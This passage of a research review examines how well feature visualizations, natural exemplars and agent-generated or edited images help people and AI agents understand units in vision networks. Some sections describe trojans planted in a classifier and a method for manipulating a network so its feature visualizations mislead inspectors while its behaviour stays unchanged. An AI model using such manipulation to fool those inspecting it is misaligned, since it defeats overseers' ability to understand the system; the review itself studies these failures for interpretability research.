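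The test images came from photographs that activate a unit very strongly. For each photograph x, the researchers tried every position p for the covering square and recorded the activation a(x with p covered). They kept two versions:

- the one in which the square lowers the activation most, min over p of a(x with p covered)
- the one in which the activation stays highest, max over p of a(x with p covered)

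Participants saw the original and both covered versions, and chose which covered version activates the unit more. Both options come from the same photograph, so recognising the kind of scene that activates the unit no longer helps. To do well, participants had to know which part of the scene activates it. This removes most of the advantage that natural references may have had in the first task.

A photograph partly covered by a square is an unusual image, so the researchers checked whether the squares disrupted the network in general. They compared the network's five most likely labels for each photograph before and after covering, and the two lists overlapped for 97.8% of images. This criterion is lenient and concerns the network's final output more than any single unit, but the result makes general disruption unlikely.

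The experiment covered 18 units of InceptionV1, with 50 online participants in each of five groups. One group saw nine feature visualizations as references, another saw nine natural exemplars, and a third saw five exemplars and four feature visualizations. The fourth group saw exemplars with everything blurred except the patch that affected the unit most. The fifth saw no references.

People without references were right 60% of the time. Those shown feature visualizations were right 67% of the time according to the results section and 68% according to the abstract (±4 points). The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. Every group with references did significantly better than the group without them, but feature visualizations had no significant advantage over any of the alternatives.

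Even the improvement over having no reference images is modest. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that, without references, simply choosing the version that leaves the main object visible would be right 63% of the time, as would choosing the version in which the square hides the more uniform patch. People who had studied nine reference images of any kind beat these rules by only about four percentage points.

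The scores are low because the task is hard, not because participants were careless. Two of the researchers did the whole task under every condition and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the public. The square is 40% as wide as the picture, which makes it too large to cover an eye without covering much of the face, and its two positions can overlap. People tended to do better when the unit's activation differed more between the two versions.

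This difficulty limits what we can conclude from the tie. Scores ran from 60% without help to about 70% for the researchers themselves, with margins of error of 3 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage of a few points for either kind of image. The result for the blurred photographs also suggests that the experiment could miss a real advantage, because they helped no more than the other images even though they directly marked the important patch nine times.

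The experiment does count against the stronger claim that feature visualizations give people a causal understanding that photographs can't. If they did, people should have done better with them than with photographs on this task in particular. Natural exemplars had led by 10 to 19 points in the first task, with a full set of references, but that lead also disappeared. This fits the suspicion that some of the lead came from people recognising familiar kinds of scene, though a harder task could also have hidden it.

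Other ways of making feature visualizations may work better than the method of Olah and colleagues. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) repeated the covered-patch task with their own method, MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (how it lines up with the others). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and optimizes only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly from phase. This keeps out the fine, high-contrast patterns that spoil many feature visualizations of newer networks.

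The 174 participants judged output scores of three networks, including a vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches and computes how they relate to one another. People who saw images made by the older 2017 method did no better than people who saw none, while people who saw MACO's images did significantly better than those who saw the older ones. So the 2017 method's poor results don't show that all synthetic images are unhelpful. However, no group saw natural exemplars, so the experiment doesn't show whether MACO's images would match or beat them. Fel and colleagues also point out that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something unnatural, an informative picture of it may have to look unnatural too.

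### Other models and less extreme photographs

In the largest comparison, people again chose between two different photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine models, from the classifier used in the earlier studies to much larger and more recent ones. They sampled 84 units from each model and collected 30 answers per unit, with 63 people for each model and kind of reference. They mainly tested whether people understand units better in larger models or models trained on more data, and found no improvement.

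People scored about 80% on every model with natural exemplars. The researchers made feature visualizations for seven of the nine models, leaving out the two vision transformers because no accepted method existed for them. People scored higher with natural exemplars on all seven. One of these was a ResNet-50 classifier trained to withstand adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image that mislead a network. Earlier work had suggested that such training leads to clearer feature visualizations, and people did score substantially higher with this model's visualizations than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, though still far lower than with natural exemplars.

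Earlier researchers had tuned the method for a single network, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that those settings did not carry over to other models. Poor settings might have put the synthetic images at a disadvantage, so they adjusted the procedure for each unit and required every set of synthetic images to activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. Bad tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for the result, although an image that strongly activates a unit isn't necessarily one that people can understand.

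For every model, participants were more confident with photographs than with feature visualizations. For almost all models, they were also right more often when they felt sure about the photographs. This was true for at most two models with feature visualizations, so a person's confidence about what a synthetic image shows is a poor guide to whether they are right.

The researchers then made the task harder for two models, the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained to match pictures with captions. They kept the same references but took the test photographs from slightly less extreme parts of the unit's range. In the first step, the strong photograph was at the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Scores fell sharply with natural exemplars and almost to chance with feature visualizations. With natural exemplars, they fell further at the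 95th and 85th percentiles.

A score of 80% on the easy version therefore shows that people can recognise the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. It is much weaker evidence that they understand how the unit responds to ordinary pictures, whether the reference images are synthetic or natural.

One possible objection is that the photographs that activate a unit most strongly may differ in kind from those slightly further down, so the harder task would test people on something the reference images never showed. For 15 units of another model, the researchers found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't rule the objection out, because photographs of quite different things can produce similar activations.

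### Right answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task itself. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they reran the task for two of the models from 2023. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. If the task measured only how well people understand the unit's preferred feature, scores should have dropped to 50%.

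Colin and colleagues cite original scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for a vision transformer. Without useful strong references, the scores dropped to 60.0% and 53.6%, both significantly above chance. People could still work out what the unit was not about and choose the other photograph. So 10 of ResNet-50's 33 points above chance did not depend on useful strong references. Measured from the new baselines, the vision transformer is ahead of ResNet-50 instead of behind it.

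Colin and colleagues used only photographs in this control, so it doesn't show how much elimination helped people who saw feature visualizations. It may well have helped them less, because a synthetic image made to produce a low activation can be very hard to recognise. More useful weak references could therefore explain some of the lead for natural exemplars, but they can't explain all of it. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw one strong reference and no weak ones couldn't use elimination, and photographs still led by 73% to 64%.

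### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

The direct comparison of synthetic and natural images comes from three studies, all co-written by Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel. These studies compared the two kinds of image only in convolutional networks. Five studies with human participants from 2025 and 2026 examine related questions, but none repeats the comparison.

The most thorough of these is the main study by Colin and colleagues, which covers six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections so that developers can adapt them to many tasks. The study used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single channels. These features should be less likely to respond to several unrelated things. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine natural exemplars and maps of where the feature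 was active in them. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in a sentence. They could not answer by elimination because there was no second photograph to rule out.

On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a click on the most active spot, the larger of the two conventionally trained models scored 86. The four foundation models, all similar to it in size, scored between 71 and 80. Features active in small, compact regions were easier to understand, and models with more compact features scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.91, though across only six models). People were most confident in their written descriptions of features from DINOv2, the foundation model with the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. Confidence was again a poor guide to understanding, this time when photographs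 were also on the screen.

Everyone in the study saw the synthetic image and the photographs together, so we can't tell from the results what either contributed. The only evidence here on whether combining them helps comes from the covered-patch experiment, where the mixed group did no better than people who saw only one kind of image.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared several kinds of feature visualization with one another. Its own method adjusts an image until the network's internal activations are distributed as they are for a set of real images, instead of making the activation as high as possible. For an inner unit, the real images are the patches of photographs that activate it most. Fifty-eight participants rated how well synthetic images matched a given word or the natural image patches that most activated a unit, and described other synthetic images in their own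 words. VITAL's images did better than those of the older methods, including MACO, on all three tasks.

The second of these tasks used natural images as the standard of comparison, so a synthetic image could come close to the exemplars but not beat them. The ratings also measure resemblance, whereas the earlier experiments measured whether people could predict an activation. Because the method starts from a unit's exemplars, its images lose some of the independence from the dataset that made feature visualization attractive. If the exemplars all show birds on branches, the synthetic image may include branches too. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving less weight to parts of the network's activity that contribute little to the unit.

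The other three studies used only or mainly photographs. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students answered yes, maybe or no to whether features were interpretable. The study used strongly activating photographs instead of optimized images, citing earlier findings that optimized images are less effective and harder to interpret in vision transformers.

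*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) tested whether people could detect what a channel represents, both in networks trained in different ways and in an untrained one. Participants saw a target group of 24 photographs from one end of a channel's range and chose which of two other groups matched it. One of these groups came from the same end and the other from the opposite end.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked for finer predictions than a choice between two options. Its 21 initial participants studied five strongly activating photographs for each of two units, one responsive to bare branches and the other to bodies of water. They wrote down what they thought each unit responded to, then marked whether they expected low, medium or high activation in each of 16 regions of ten further photographs. Half of those photographs were random, so the test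 was not limited to the unit's strongest responses. Participants took 25 minutes on average to do this for only two units.

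## Do the human studies apply to images made by agents?

The synthetic images in the experiments on predicting activations were all optimized feature visualizations. No published study appears to have asked people to predict how strongly a unit would respond to new pictures after seeing images from a text-to-image model or an instruction-following editor. Borowski and colleagues found that natural exemplars help people more than feature visualizations do (92% correct against 82% in their first experiment), but without such a study, this finding applies to agent-made images only by analogy.

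### The nearest experiments with people

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues implanted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a flaw that makes a network give a wrong output whenever a certain trigger appears. One made the classifier tend to label pictures containing a fork as a cicada. Nine methods each produced images meant to reveal the triggers, and 1,000 people tried to pick each trigger from eight options. The researchers knew the right answers because they had implanted the trojans themselves.

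Feature visualizations made in the style of Olah and colleagues were among the least helpful images. The most helpful included both patches from an image generator and natural pictures pasted into other photographs, which is mildly encouraging for agents. However, the researchers made the patches by adjusting the generator, or its internal settings, until the patches fooled the classifier, rather than by prompting it. A different kind of feature visualization, which draws the picture with a small network, was also among the most helpful, so optimization alone doesn't make an image unhelpful. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any of the nine methods, where guessing would give 12.5%. The flaws were also planted, which probably made them easier to find than natural ones.

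A follow-up competition included images much more like those an agent makes. An entry named FEUD optimized a rough version of the trigger, described it using a model that matches images with text, and then had a diffusion model redraw it using that description. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, judged FEUD's images the most realistic, but a different entry set the record for helping people identify triggers. The competitors also had to guess four secret triggers. The FEUD team identified three and mistook the fourth, a carrot, for a basket. Two entries identified all four, and one of them produced only lists of words instead of images.

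The closest human evidence on edited images comes from *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022). They trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of cartoon animal that differ in leg position. They also made the animal's colour help predict the answer in the training pictures. One group of participants saw pictures that changed step by step as the classifier's score rose or fell, and another saw a grid of unaltered pictures sorted by score. Participants then judged which attributes mattered to the classifier. Across the study's 240 participants, the altered pictures helped about as much as the grid overall, and more for some attributes.

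An altered picture is therefore not automatically better evidence for a human reader than a well-chosen set of unaltered ones. But these altered pictures are only loosely comparable to the ones agents make. The classifier was built to run in reverse and produce the altered pictures itself, so there was no separate editor to make mistakes. The pictures were also changed in whatever way raised the score, while an agent names one change and tests it.

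Other studies have shown people diffusion images for tasks other than predicting a response. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) had people judge whether altered photographs looked realistic and showed features of the intended class. In *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023), ten people per question compared groups of images linked to different regions of the human brain, judging, for example, which group contained more realistic faces. They did this separately for generated and natural images.

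People have used prompted images to study units. The eight researchers who worked with MAIA's tools could generate and edit images as MAIA did, and their labels scored about as well as MAIA's: 4.15 against 3.50 for ResNet-152, 1.97 against 1.93 for the vision transformer DINO, and 3.29 against 3.41 for CLIP's image encoder. The comparison is rough because the researchers labelled only a quarter of the units. They also had natural exemplars throughout, so we can't tell from the scores what the generated images contributed.

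### Optimized pixels and realistic scenes

A text-to-image model is trained on real pictures, so it tends to produce recognisable objects, while an optimizer has no built-in tendency to do so. The human studies therefore probably underestimate how easily people can interpret agent-made images.

Because of the same training, agents' images lack the main advantage claimed for feature visualization. If an optimized image shows only feathers, they are probably there because they raised the activation. But when an agent prompts for feathers, the generator may add a bird and a branch because these appear with feathers in its training pictures. In this respect, a generated image is more like a natural exemplar than a feature visualization. An agent can reduce the problem by prompting for a bird with its feathers hidden, or for feathers with no bird.

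In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to make images that strongly activate one feature of a vision model, while also steering the images towards a fixed phrase. As they steered harder, the content changed greatly, but the activation stayed between 16 and 18. Even when a vivid scene produces a high activation, much of its content may therefore come from the prompt.

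Prompts also limit what an agent can test. An agent can only get images that it can describe in words and the generator can draw, whereas optimized pixels can take almost any form. This is a disadvantage for studying units that respond to textures or shapes with no common name. Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER, a method that searches for words to put in a prompt, on one feature. Its best images reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of language, but this example is not convincing, because the feature seems to respond to wing-like shapes and an agent could have tried "wings". The problem may instead be DEXTER's search.

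They also ran a blinded study of how clear different synthetic images look. They took 100 features at random from those with high activations in DINOv3, a recent vision model, and made four images of each with three methods:

- MACO optimizes the image itself, as in the human studies of Fel and colleagues.
- DiffExplainer optimizes the prompt of a diffusion model. It doesn't search through words, but adjusts the numbers that stand for five words in the prompt.
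- EnergyDPS, their own method, has no prompt and steers a diffusion model towards higher activation at each denoising step.

Four people and two AI models saw each set of four images without being told which method it came from. They described what the images had in common and rated how clearly the images showed it, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (a very clear one).

| Method | Mean of four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
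|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

DiffExplainer, the closest of the three to an agent's prompting, uses a diffusion model, but its images were no clearer to people than optimized pixels. An agent's images may still be clearer than DiffExplainer's, because an agent writes ordinary phrases, while DiffExplainer can use numbers that correspond to no phrase.

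The human ratings are also noisy. One person's ratings of MACO averaged 1.02 and another's averaged 2.77. Zhou and colleagues also publish each of the four people's averages, but the means of those averages, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, don't match the summary table. EnergyDPS leads on both sets of figures, but the order of the other two is uncertain.

A high rating for clarity doesn't mean that a description is accurate. Suppose a unit responds to any thin curve, and a generator produces four sharp pictures of a crescent moon. All six raters could write "crescent moon" and give the set a 4, but they would be wrong about the unit. Zhou and colleagues also measured how far the raters' descriptions agreed, and EnergyDPS did best again, but raters can agree on a wrong description, as in this example. The researchers tuned the methods to reach similar activations, so the images did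 excite the features, but they didn't test which part of each image was responsible or ask the raters to predict the response to a new photograph. The raters didn't score natural exemplars either, so the study can't show whether any of these images are clearer than photographs.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE's pictures with those of DiffExplainer and DEXTER on ResNet-50 units that had learned to associate the wrong things with a class, such as "bathing cap". LINE's pictures activated the units more than DEXTER's did on average, but often less than DiffExplainer's. Zaigrajew and colleagues think DiffExplainer gets its high activations partly from meaningless artifacts, and describe LINE's pictures as more natural and easier to interpret. No ratings from independent viewers support that judgement. The comparison also provides little evidence about the images in the human studies, because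 DiffExplainer and DEXTER optimize prompts instead of pixels.

One of LINE's failures in this comparison shows how clean pictures can mislead. Its images produced low activations for a feature that the researchers discuss as "graduation attire". They attribute this to the feature being hard to describe and the search starting from unrelated ImageNet labels. Someone who saw only LINE's pictures would find them easy to interpret and wouldn't know that other images activate the unit more.

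### Agents as readers and experimenters

The human participants only had to choose a picture, and some chose correctly without being able to explain how. An agent has to describe what it notices, so it can't benefit from recognizing a pattern it can't put into words. But the agent sees the activation for each image, which the participants did not.

The evidence on how well AI models read such images is mixed. In the trojan experiment, Casper and colleagues gave people and CLIP the same multiple-choice questions, and people answered better and more consistently than CLIP. But CLIP dates from 2021 and only matches images with text or other images, so the result is weak evidence about current vision-language models.

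With the full set of tools, MAIA and human researchers were about equal. Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested both on artificial units, which they built from an object detector so that each responded to a known concept. Human judges compared the two labels for each unit with the correct label and preferred MAIA's 53% of the time. This result doesn't depend on scoring with generated images. However, the artificial units respond only to things that a detector can find, and many real units aren't limited to these.

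LINE differs because its language model never receives the pictures, so how easy they are to interpret doesn't affect its search. It matters only to the person who later uses a picture to check the label. The human studies apply directly to that person, because they repeatedly found that confidence is a poor guide to understanding. A realistic picture with a neat label may well increase confidence more than a strange optimized one.

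Agents also choose their images as they go. In the human studies, a fixed procedure selected the references, and participants could not ask for another picture to test a guess. An agent can ask for a child in a bow tie, see a low activation and drop its guess. This should make agent-made images more useful than the same number of fixed references, if the agent looks for cases that could prove its guess wrong.

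But an agent, unlike a fixed procedure, can choose images that favour its own hypothesis. If its hypothesis is that a unit responds to bow ties, it will request images of bow ties, and its log will fill with them. A reviewer who sees only those images sees a sample chosen on the basis of the explanation being tested. None of the human studies measured this risk.

### Can prompted images mislead as feature visualizations do?

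Feature visualizations are difficult to read, but a more basic objection is that they can be manipulated. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualizations almost at will while leaving its behaviour on photographs nearly unchanged.

Their first method adds a small circuit to the network. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to donuts. The circuit contains a detector that distinguishes photographs from feature visualizations, and a new unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when it is a feature visualization. Anyone who optimizes an image for the new unit will get a donut, although the unit does not respond to donuts in photographs. The detector was right 99.49% of the time. When the researchers used such circuits to change the visualizations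 of every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The second method, which needs no detector, adds a component that outputs zero at all the activation levels the researchers saw with photographs and switches on above the highest of them. Optimized images usually produce activations far above that level, so the component determines what they look like. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

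Both methods require tampering with the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They tested whether feature visualizations for the output classes activate the same units throughout the network as photographs of those classes do. On their similarity scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Feature visualizations scored close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third.

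Some of these arguments apply to prompted images more than others. The second method works because optimization drives activations to extremes. A prompted image can activate a unit more than every exemplar does, as MAIA's underwater picture did, but no optimizer adjusts its pixels to push the activation to an extreme, so this method should be much less effective against an agent.

The detector circuit could in principle work against generated images. It would be harder to build, because these images look much more like photographs and its builder would have to anticipate which generator the agent uses. An agent that relied on generated images alone would report donuts. An agent that also looked at natural exemplars might notice the mismatch, because the exemplars would show feathers but generated feathers would leave the unit inactive.

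The similarity test doesn't require optimized images, so anyone could run it on generated ones. The result for feature visualizations may not apply to them, because a generated cat has fur, ears and a plausible background and may well activate many of the same units as a photographed cat. Geirhos and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, so passing it would not prove that an image is good evidence.

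Their mathematical argument applies most widely, because it doesn't depend on how anyone made the image. Suppose you know only the inputs that give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the values f_max and f_min at those points. You want to predict the activation f(x) for a new image x. If you always guess halfway between the two values, your error can never exceed

(f_max − f_min)/2.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. A function's highest and lowest points don't determine its shape elsewhere, so for any rule, there is another network with the same highest and lowest points where the rule's error is at least this large for some image.

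This is a problem for natural exemplars and for any agent that reports only the images with the highest activations. An agent that also records weak and middling responses has more evidence, but a limited number of tests can't guarantee predictions for every other image without some assumption about the unit. The theorem concerns the worst case, and real networks are not chosen to make an observer's predictions fail. People in the human studies did predict better than chance from feature visualizations.

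Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualizations to explore and not to confirm, and always alongside other methods such as photographs. They add that even the combination may be unreliable, because an attacker can manipulate natural exemplars too. The advice also applies to agents' images that come from a search for high activations. Augustin and colleagues similarly checked generated images against photographs. They optimized a diffusion model's inputs to find pictures on which two classifiers disagreed, and found that one classifier labelled stone bridges as "steel arch bridge". They then retrieved real photographs of stone bridges and saw the same mistake.

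### MAIA with exemplars only or generated images only

The closest direct evidence on what generated images add for an agent comes from an experiment in which Rott Shaham and colleagues changed MAIA's tools. One version could use only natural exemplars from ImageNet. Another could use only images generated by Stable Diffusion v1.5. A third used DALL-E 3, a newer text-to-image model from OpenAI, in place of Stable Diffusion. The researchers ran these versions on the quarter of the units that people had also labelled.

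To score each label, they generated images that should activate the unit if the label is right, and neutral images that should not. A good label produces a high average activation on the first set and a low one on the second.

| Tested model | Images | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Should activate | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| | Neutral | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.53 |
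| DINO | Should activate | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| | Neutral | −0.37 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| CLIP | Should activate | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| | Neutral | 1.90 | 1.75 | 1.90 |

For ResNet-152, exemplars and Stable Diffusion images led to almost equally good labels. For CLIP, labels from exemplars barely separated the two sets of images, with a difference of 0.44, while labels from Stable Diffusion images separated them by 1.87. Generated images also led to somewhat better labels for DINO. In the human studies, however, natural images did better than synthetic ones.

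The scoring can explain at least part of this reversal. Every score in the table comes from generated images, which favours labels that MAIA developed by looking at generated images. If a unit responds to something in the generator's style, an agent working with that generator may include it in the label, and this mistake will then raise the label's score on the test images. The human studies had the opposite bias, since they tested people on photographs.

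DALL-E 3 raised the scores for ResNet-152 and CLIP but not for DINO, where the average for images that should activate the unit fell from 1.98 to 1.88. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that better tools could improve MAIA. That is plausible, given the mistakes Stable Diffusion v1.5 makes, but they do not specify which generator made the scoring images. If DALL-E 3 made them for its own results, part of the increase could come from better test images instead of better labels. It is also unclear from their description whether the DALL-E 3 version could still use exemplars. If it could, it had an advantage over the Stable Diffusion version that was unrelated to the generator.

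The researchers also report that neither restricted version matched the full MAIA on average, and that MAIA does best when it starts with exemplars and then tests its ideas on generated images. This agrees with the advice to combine methods, but the support is limited because they tested only about 25 units per model, gave no margins of error in the table, and did not repeat the scoring on photographs.

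## Do the image tools make the change the agent asked for, and no other?

An edit tests a feature only if the editor changes that feature and nothing else. If the editor ignores the instruction, the agent will usually miss any effect the feature has. If the editor makes extra changes, the agent can attribute their effects to the feature by mistake.

### Instructions the tools don't carry out

Rott Shaham and colleagues show examples of MAIA's image tools failing but don't count the failures. Besides the misplaced attributes and the failed vase edit described earlier, they report that InstructPix2Pix had trouble with changes defined relative to other objects, such as moving a cup to the left of a plate. Edits still failed occasionally even when the agent asked to replace something, such as a bow tie with a plain shirt, instead of deleting it.

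Replacing an object also complicates the result, because the edit removes one thing and adds another. If the activation stays high after the shirt replaces the bow tie, the unit may not need the bow tie, or it may also respond to shirts. An agent can distinguish between these explanations by trying several replacements.

A failed edit, like a generated picture that doesn't match its prompt, puts a false observation in the log. Suppose a unit responds to people, and the agent asks the editor to replace a man on a sofa with a vase. If the editor returns the picture almost unchanged, the activation stays high, and unless the agent notices that the man is still there, it may decide that the unit responds to sofas.

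An agent would easily notice the man, but it could miss other editing failures, because the function that runs the tested model returns each picture with everything darkened outside the region where the unit responded. For example, Rott Shaham and colleagues built an artificial unit that responds to a dog only if there is a leash in the picture, and it highlights only the dog. If an agent asks the editor to turn the leash into a ribbon and the editor leaves it unchanged, the leash will be in the darkened part of the picture.

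Averaging over many edits still underestimates the fall in activation if the editor sometimes fails to make the requested change. If it makes the change in a fraction p of attempts and otherwise returns the picture unchanged, the average fall is p times the true one. For example, if the true fall is 3.0 and the editor makes the change half the time, the agent measures 1.5.

### Two tests of SAIA with a faulty generator

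Li and colleagues tested whether SAIA could cope with a faulty text-to-image model. In the first test, they replaced the agent's prompt with an empty string in half of its calls to the generator, which then returned an unrelated picture. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials, either while experimenting or when reviewing its conclusion. It then changed its approach or ignored the bad pictures.

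An unrelated picture is about the easiest failure to detect, and SAIA missed one in five. The test doesn't measure how often it would detect swapped colours on a red cup and a blue table. Li and colleagues don't report the number of trials or whether the final conclusions were correct. If there were ten corrupted trials, eight successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the true detection rate. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the interval would be about 71% to 87%.

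Ignoring badly drawn pictures is sensible, but an agent that sees a picture and its score together may be quicker to dismiss the picture as badly drawn when the score contradicts its hypothesis. The examples in SAIA's manual show each picture with its score beside it.

The second test used a tie detector that Li and colleagues had built to depend on the presence of a man. The researchers replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of cases and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependence at all five levels, but it needed more rounds when the generator's bias towards men matched the detector's.

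If every "person wearing a tie" is a man, the detector scores all the pictures highly and the agent has nothing to compare them with. Even without tampering, the researchers' generator almost always drew a man for that prompt. A generator and a vision model trained on similar photographs will probably share many such associations, so the generator's defaults may often hide the dependence the agent is looking for.

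The test favoured SAIA in two ways. The researchers altered only the phrase "a person", so the agent could still get an image of a woman by asking for one. SAIA's instructions also list gender among the biases to look for, which gave it a reason to ask. The result shows that SAIA can overcome a skewed default for an attribute named in its instructions, at least for one detector. If the researchers ran each level once, five successes out of five would fit a true success rate as low as 48%.

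When the generator doesn't follow a prompt, SAIA often edits one of the natural exemplars instead. The edit starts from a real photograph, but the result then depends on the editor.

### How well newer tools follow instructions

Image tools have improved much since MAIA. GenEval, a common test for text-to-image models, uses object detectors to check pictures against about 550 short prompts that specify objects, counts, colours and positions. The method in *RAISE* (2026) scored 0.94 out of 1 overall and 0.87 on attaching attributes to the right objects, the task on which Stable Diffusion v1.5 did poorly, so about one prompt in eight of this kind still fails. The method reached these scores by checking its pictures and refining them over several rounds, so an agent that accepts the first picture should get worse results.

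GenEval's prompts are also simple. *FiRe* (2026) describes a harder version, GenEval++, which combines more attributes, counts and positions in each prompt, so generators are less likely to score near the maximum. Earlier tests reviewed in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) showed that a generator's rank depends on the kind of prompt. An agent's designers therefore learn more from scores on the kinds of prompt their agent writes than from an overall ranking.

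The most useful tests of image editors score the requested change separately from whether everything else was preserved. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka, 2026) gave editors printed worksheets with tasks such as marking the point where two lines cross or copying a circled letter. An automatic check recorded whether the answer was in the right place, then whether the rest of the worksheet was preserved. Each editor produced 2,200 outputs.

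| Editor | Made the change | Made the change and kept the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 53.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (Alibaba) | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B (Black Forest Labs) | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 14.6% | under 0.1% |

InstructPix2Pix, MAIA's editor, made the requested change in 322 outputs but left the rest of the worksheet unchanged in only one of them. Nano Banana Pro left the rest unchanged in 92% of the outputs where it made the change. Worksheets probably exaggerate the difference, because a slightly redrawn line counts as damage on a worksheet but would hardly matter in a picture of a dog on grass. The scores in the first column are also low partly because the editors had to solve puzzles, which agents rarely need them to do.

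In *TECCI*, Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used photographs and artworks that one of them had photographed and never put online. Five people each gave every edited picture three ratings from 1 to 5, for whether it followed the instruction, left everything else alone, and looked good. An edit passed a criterion if its average rating was at least 4.5.

| Editor | Followed the instruction | Left the rest alone | Passed all three criteria |
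|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 46.0% | 42.1% | 22.3% |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 46.9% | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 45.6% | 35.3% | 19.7% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 41.4% | 38.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 42.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |

GPT Image 1.5 followed instructions nearly as well as the other editors but changed far more of the image than it should have. This is a serious fault for an agent's experiments, and someone choosing an editor by how well it follows instructions would not notice it.

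Agrawal and colleagues chose these edits because they were hard, and 4.5 is a strict threshold, so the percentages would be higher for typical requests. The differences between kinds of edit are more useful to an agent. On the instructions the researchers wrote by hand, Nano Banana 2 passed nearly 80% of colour changes, while every editor generally passed fewer than 20% of requests to add or remove an object. An agent can therefore test more reliably whether a unit responds to red than whether it responds to a bow tie.

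Retrying a failed edit often doesn't help. In *HYPE-EDIT-1*, Chan and Allen (2026) ran 100 marketing and design edits ten times each and had five people judge every result. Many of the instructions ended with a request to keep everything else the same. Nano Banana Pro passed 63.8% of attempts, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which LINE's researchers used for their editing test, passed 45.4%. A model from Chan and Allen's own company had the highest pass rate, 82.7%.

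Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 produced at least one good edit in four attempts for 57.4% of tasks. If every task had the same 45.4% chance of success on each attempt, that figure would be 91% (1 − 0.546⁴). The failures were concentrated in particular tasks, so an agent whose edit fails should try a different edit of the same feature, not just a new random seed.

The newest editors may be better at leaving the rest of a picture alone. In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested 58 editing methods and found that recent models preserve appearance well but mostly fail to work out what an instruction implies, such as how a scene would look some time later. The best model, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, succeeded on 56.6% of tasks. Most of an agent's instructions, such as replacing a dog with a cat, don't need this kind of reasoning.

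Their finding on preservation looks more favorable than the TECCI results, but the two studies tested different models against different standards. *MIEScore* (2026), which covers edits that combine several source images, lists local detail and overall consistency among the main remaining problems, although GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro did well.

### Changes that nobody asked for

An image editor can make the requested change and also alter the background, the light or the texture of a surface. *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement* (2026) reports that Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5 sometimes changed a photograph's content when asked only to adjust its tones or brighten a dark scene.

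People who rate edited pictures may miss faint changes that a vision model responds to, so a high rating for preservation doesn't guarantee that a unit's activation will stay the same.

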